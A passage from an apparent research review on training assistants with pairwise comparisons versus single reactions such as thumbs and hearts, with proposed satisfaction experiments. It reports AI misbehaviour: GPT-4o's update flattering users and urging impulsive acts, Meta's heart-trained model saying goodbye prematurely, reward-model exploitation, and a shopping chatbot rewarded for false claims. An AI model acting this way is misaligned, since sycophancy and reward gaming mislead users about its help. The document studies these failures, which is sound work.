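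People's choices may not be settled either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's preferences between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. People who missed a swap probably didn't care much for long about the difference that had decided their choice. This fits Hsee and Zhang's view that a difference loses importance once the comparison is over, but it fits equally well with people having chosen carelessly.

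### The missing measure of satisfaction

None of these studies measured how satisfied people were after using an answer. The single ratings in the Alpaca study came from paid workers who hadn't asked the questions and didn't need the answers, and each worker probably rated hundreds of them. Rating answers singly is closer to separate evaluation than comparing them is, but we still can't assume the ratings are right where they conflict with the pairwise choices.

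A direct test could start with the pairs where people's ratings and choices favour opposite answers, because the two methods agree on all other pairs with a clear winner. In the Alpaca data, 71 of the 500 pairs had this conflict. Researchers could collect such pairs for questions that people really ask, then give each asker one of the two answers at random. A week later, they could ask whether the answer had solved her problem and whether she had needed to look elsewhere.

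The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose that satisfaction on a seven-point scale has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that answers that win comparisons leave people 0.3 points less satisfied on average than answers that win on ratings. Researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

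## What happens when models are trained on reactions to single responses

Developers can avoid side-by-side comparison by training on the reactions users already give to single responses. A tenant who taps the thumbs-up under an answer about her lease has usually seen only that answer, and unlike a paid labeller, she asked the question and needs the answer. Meta and OpenAI have both trained assistants partly on such reactions, and their experience suggests that removing the comparison is not enough to make labels predict satisfaction reliably.

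### How a model learns from a thumb

The simplest method is to train a model to predict the reaction. It reads a conversation x and a response y and returns a score u(x, y), and σ(u) is its estimate of the probability that the user will react. If s is 1 when the user reacted and 0 when she didn't, the penalty during training is

$$-\big[s\log\sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\big]$$

The penalty for a reaction to a single response depends only on that response's score, unlike the penalty for a pairwise label, so the scores have a fixed zero point. But that zero point reflects how often people react, not whether they found the answer adequate. If nobody reacts, an answer that solved the problem and a useless one both count as 0.

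A developer can also train the assistant directly on responses that people have marked as good or bad, with no reward model in between. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based their method on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where π_θ is the probability that the assistant in training gives the response, and π_ref is again the original model's probability. So r measures how much likelier training has made this response. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the responses that the assistant now gives, which measures how far it has drifted overall. The value of a response is then

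$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if people marked it good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r(x,y))\big) & \text{if people marked it bad} \end{cases}$$

Training minimises the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D for good responses and λ_U for bad ones. Developers can adjust these two weights to compensate for having far more of one kind of response than the other. With ten bad examples for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues would give each good example 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one. The constant β controls how quickly v levels off.

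With both weights at 1 and β at 0.1, a good response has a loss of 0.5 when r equals z₀, 0.27 when r is 10 higher, and 0.05 when r is 30 higher. Training therefore does little more to make a good response likelier once r is far above z₀.

This curve is shaped much like Hsee and Zhang's curve for separate evaluation, but it depends on how much training has changed a response's probability, not on how good the response seems to someone. The formula doesn't represent what a tenant would consider an adequate answer.

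Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) works well without pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on pairs and, like KTO, uses no separate reward model. One model answered 40.0% of a set of school mathematics questions correctly after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. It still answered 50.0% correctly when KTO used only one response from each pair. All three versions scored about 58% on a test of general knowledge.

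Ethayarajh and colleagues took their labels from comparisons, marking the preferred response in each pair as good and the other as bad. Even when they discarded one response from each pair, the label on the remaining response came from comparing the two. Their results show that developers can train models on unpaired labels, but not whether someone who had seen only one response would have given the same labels.

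### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has tried training on the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about 0.1% of responses get a heart, so the team raised the share to 10% in the training data to give the model enough examples to learn from. They then trained the model on a million responses to predict hearts.

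They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts received. All three also learned from a safety score and from a helpfulness score based on annotators' comparisons. Each user got one version at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
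| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million responses to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to almost 19%.

The assistant became more cheerful, and the biggest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It also began to say goodbye too early. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so responses that contained "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

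People gave these hearts without seeing a second response, so distinction bias can't have caused the goodbyes. Training on single reactions removed that possible source of error but introduced another, because people react at particular moments and for reasons that have little to do with whether the answer helped. The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the score came from a model trained on comparisons, so anyone who distrusts comparisons has reason to distrust the score too.

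Training on heart reactions barely changed the length of the answers, whereas people who vote on pairs of answers tend to choose longer ones. But Han and colleagues had made sure beforehand that their heart model had little preference for length, so we can't conclude from this result that people stop rewarding length when they see one answer at a time, which would support Hsee and Zhang's theory.

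Han and colleagues call hearts a solid proxy for satisfaction. As part of their evidence, they cite a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes in heart rates across ten earlier models. This strong correlation shows only that past hearts predict future hearts. They also found that new users who gave hearts more often on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of responses with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same increase for thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

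The analysis adjusted for how many prompts people sent on the first day, but enthusiastic people may still give more hearts and come back more often. The largest increase in the experiment was from 0.1% of responses to 0.128%, or 0.028 percentage points. Even if the whole link were causal, Han and colleagues' estimate implies that this increase would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%. If half of new users normally return, about 5 more in every 100,000 would do so.

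Meta relied more on comparisons in a later project. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained AI characters for people to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried predicting hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether a user replied within ten minutes, but considered them all noisy. It used only predicted replies and predicted thumbs-up, and only to help select training examples. The main reward came from annotators who compared responses.

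Meta released eight new versions after the public launch in July 2024 and tested each on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used them if they used them at all). Annotators' side-by-side judgements therefore helped produce models that people used more when they saw one response at a time, which counts against the view that comparison labels are mostly misleading.

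Meta didn't release a version trained only on reactions to single responses, so its results can't show how that training compares with training on comparisons. Some of the increase had other causes, such as letting the characters generate images. People can also spend longer with a character without being glad afterwards that they did.

The eighth version's reward model scored the new responses higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, yet breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The new responses contained many more emoji, which perhaps win comparisons but make little difference in use, as distinction bias would predict. But on Meta's internal conversations, the reward model scored the new responses higher only 43.7% of the time, which fits better with Nie and colleagues' explanation that training had exploited the reward model's errors. They now try to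 keep such win rates below 65%.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is better known. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

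OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer account published on 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, said the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

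Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that memory sometimes made the flattery worse.

OpenAI's own evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

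Afterwards it said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some users try updates early and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also committed to blocking a release over a problem with the model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good.

This episode is a poor test of whether thumbs are worse than comparisons, though people sometimes treat it as proof. The thumbs were one of several changes, and neither account explains what the main reward signal was, so we don't know that comparisons had been restraining the flattery. OpenAI's tests on users included side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs, and those tests didn't stop the release. Shapira and colleagues found that training on comparisons can also increase flattery.

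The episode is better evidence that a favourable reaction to one answer may not last. Someone who reads that her business plan is brilliant may sincerely like the answer and tap the thumbs-up before she has spent her savings on the plan or noticed that the assistant calls every plan brilliant. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, says more generally that training rewards whatever seems supportive in the moment. It adds that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and find them difficult to turn into frequent training signals.

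### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested how much difference it makes to wait for the outcome before judging a conversation. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on an AI judge's choices between paired conversations. The judge chose immediately after the simulated customer's decision for one version, while for the other the judge was first shown a language model's simulation of how the purchase turned out, for example whether a television had the 8K resolution the customer required.

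Two hundred people then shopped for imaginary products whose features they couldn't see. Each used one of the two chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate choices | Chatbot trained on choices made after the outcome |
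|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement had a value of −1, and buying nothing had a value of 0. Buying a suitable product had a higher value the closer she came to paying the lowest price.

The immediate ratings didn't distinguish a chatbot that misled people from one that mostly didn't. These were single ratings by people who had used only one chatbot, so collecting more of them would not have revealed the problem. The judge compared two conversations side by side and still rewarded false claims, presumably because it couldn't check them.

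Both chatbots learned from comparisons, so the gap between them comes from the timing of the feedback, not from whether the judge saw one conversation or two. After the outcome, the gap was more than one point on a five-point scale. No chatbot learned from single ratings, so the study can't show how the effect of timing compares with the effect of showing judges one conversation at a time.

The task also made it unusually easy to wait for an outcome. One line on the screen showed whether the television was the right one, but a tenant may need a month to discover that her notice was invalid, and some advice never has a clear outcome. Liang and colleagues suggest simulating outcomes in such cases. They argue that mistakes in the simulation are less dangerous than a customer's false hopes, because the chatbot can't change the simulated facts by exaggerating. They acknowledge that long, complicated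 chains of consequences would be harder to simulate.

### Programmers who disliked the faster assistant

In coding, researchers can measure success without asking people how satisfied they are. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. Each programmer worked either with one AI model, now several generations old, or without AI. The models either suggested code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window.

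| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task, compared with no AI | 10 s longer | 64 s shorter | 78 s shorter |
| Suggestions that programmers accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat responses that they copied code from | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Helpfulness rating, out of 10 | 4.19 | 3.3 | 5.09 |

People with the larger CodeLlama model finished tasks faster than people with the smaller one, but they accepted fewer of its suggestions and found it less helpful. Nobody used more than one model, so comparison between models can't explain the mismatch.

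The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Programmers without AI took about 400 seconds per task, and only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant. The two CodeLlama models didn't differ significantly in accepted suggestions. The speed difference is better supported among people who used chat, where those with the larger model were 22.8% faster (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%).

The programmers may have been right about their own experience. The larger model took about ten seconds to answer in chat, twice as long as the others, and many people complained that its suggestions ignored the code they had already written. It could have irritated them and still saved them time. The rate at which people accepted suggestions matched their later opinion of how helpful each model was, but it was a poor guide to how quickly they worked.

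Programmers often accept a suggestion just to look at it properly and then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues found that checking whether accepted code was still there after 15, 30 and 60 seconds gave a better signal than acceptance alone. By this measure, the larger CodeLlama model did better than the smaller one, in line with the time people took.

### Waiting to see who returns

Large companies can wait for weeks and count how many users return. *SERM* (2026) reports a randomised test of a model that judges the relevance of search results. Negative feedback fell by 1.2%, and 14-day retention rose by 0.036%. Even if that means 0.036 percentage points, a simple test would need about 30 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, assuming half of users normally return. Few researchers outside large companies could run that test, and a company couldn't run it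 for every change to a model.

*GenRec* (2026), which describes a Netflix recommendation system, explains that true measures of long-term satisfaction are too noisy and arrive too late to use directly. The system's training instead gives more weight to the kinds of viewing that went with long-term satisfaction in historical data. A developer could weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the same way, by checking which ones came from people who were still satisfied a month later. However, the weights could stop working once training had changed the assistant. For example, hearts stopped being a sign of a pleasant conversation once Meta's model learned to say goodbye.

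Retention is also harder to interpret for an assistant than for a film service. A tenant may have no reason to return after getting the right notice period, but may be back the next day to ask what to do if the period was wrong. Others may return because they depend on the assistant. Developers would still have to ask people whether the answers had helped.

### An experiment that would test distinction bias directly

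None of these studies varied only whether people saw one response or two. An experiment that did could use the same question about a lease for everyone. Each participant would read an unfamiliar lease and write a letter ending the tenancy on the earliest date allowed.

The researchers would prepare four correct answers to the same how-to question. Two would list a few exceptions and two would list many, a difference of degree. In each pair, one answer would be clear and the other so muddled that it is unpleasant to use, a difference in kind. Using all four combinations avoids the problem in the chocolate study, where the larger chocolate always came with the bad memory. The researchers would also need dozens of other questions, because people might care more about exceptions in leases than in recipes.

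They would then assign people at random to one of three groups:

1. Joint viewers see two answers side by side. They choose one for a stranger who will see nothing else, and predict how satisfied a stranger would be with each.
2. Separate viewers see one answer and predict how satisfied a stranger would be with it.
3. Users receive one answer, write the letter and rate the answer immediately. A week later they learn whether the letter was valid and rate the answer again.

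Let J be the joint viewers' average prediction and U the users' average rating a week later. The overprediction for exceptions is

$$(J_{\text{many}} - J_{\text{few}}) - (U_{\text{many}} - U_{\text{few}})$$

Hsee and Zhang's theory predicts that this result will be clearly positive, and that the same calculation for clear and muddled answers will give about zero or less. Joint viewers could be wrong simply because they haven't written the letter, so the separate viewers are essential. The numbers in the table are invented and show how much more satisfying the longer list is on a seven-point scale.

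| Predicted by joint viewers | Predicted by separate viewers | Reported by users a week later | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Comparing exaggerated the difference |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | People expect too much from detail however they see it |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Comparing revealed a difference that matters in use |

Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and that a joint viewer's two predictions correlate at 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting an overprediction of 0.4 points, the researchers would need about 330 joint viewers, plus 330 users for each length of list. With another 330 separate viewers for each length, they could also detect a 0.4-point gap between joint and separate predictions.

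Some participants who see answers side by side should choose between a muddled answer with many exceptions and a clear one with few. Their choices would show whether side-by-side comparison exaggerates differences enough to reverse a label. If most people chose the muddled answer but users were happier with the clear one, that would be choice–experience inconsistency in a setting that matters to developers.

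Besides collecting ratings, the researchers could record whether the letter gave the right date, how long it took to write and whether the user looked for help elsewhere. A fourth group could see both answers and then receive one of them at random. If this group's satisfaction a week later depended more on the length of the list than other users' did, its members were probably still comparing the two answers.

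A company could go further and train four assistants, each on a different kind of feedback: choices between responses or ratings of single responses, given either immediately or after people know the outcome. Liang and colleagues have already tried choices at both times, though only with an AI judge and simulated outcomes. The company would randomly assign each new user one assistant and ask for a rating after several weeks. If waiting for the outcome improved those ratings more than switching from choices to single ratings did, the company should fund follow-up with users before changing how labellers see the answers.
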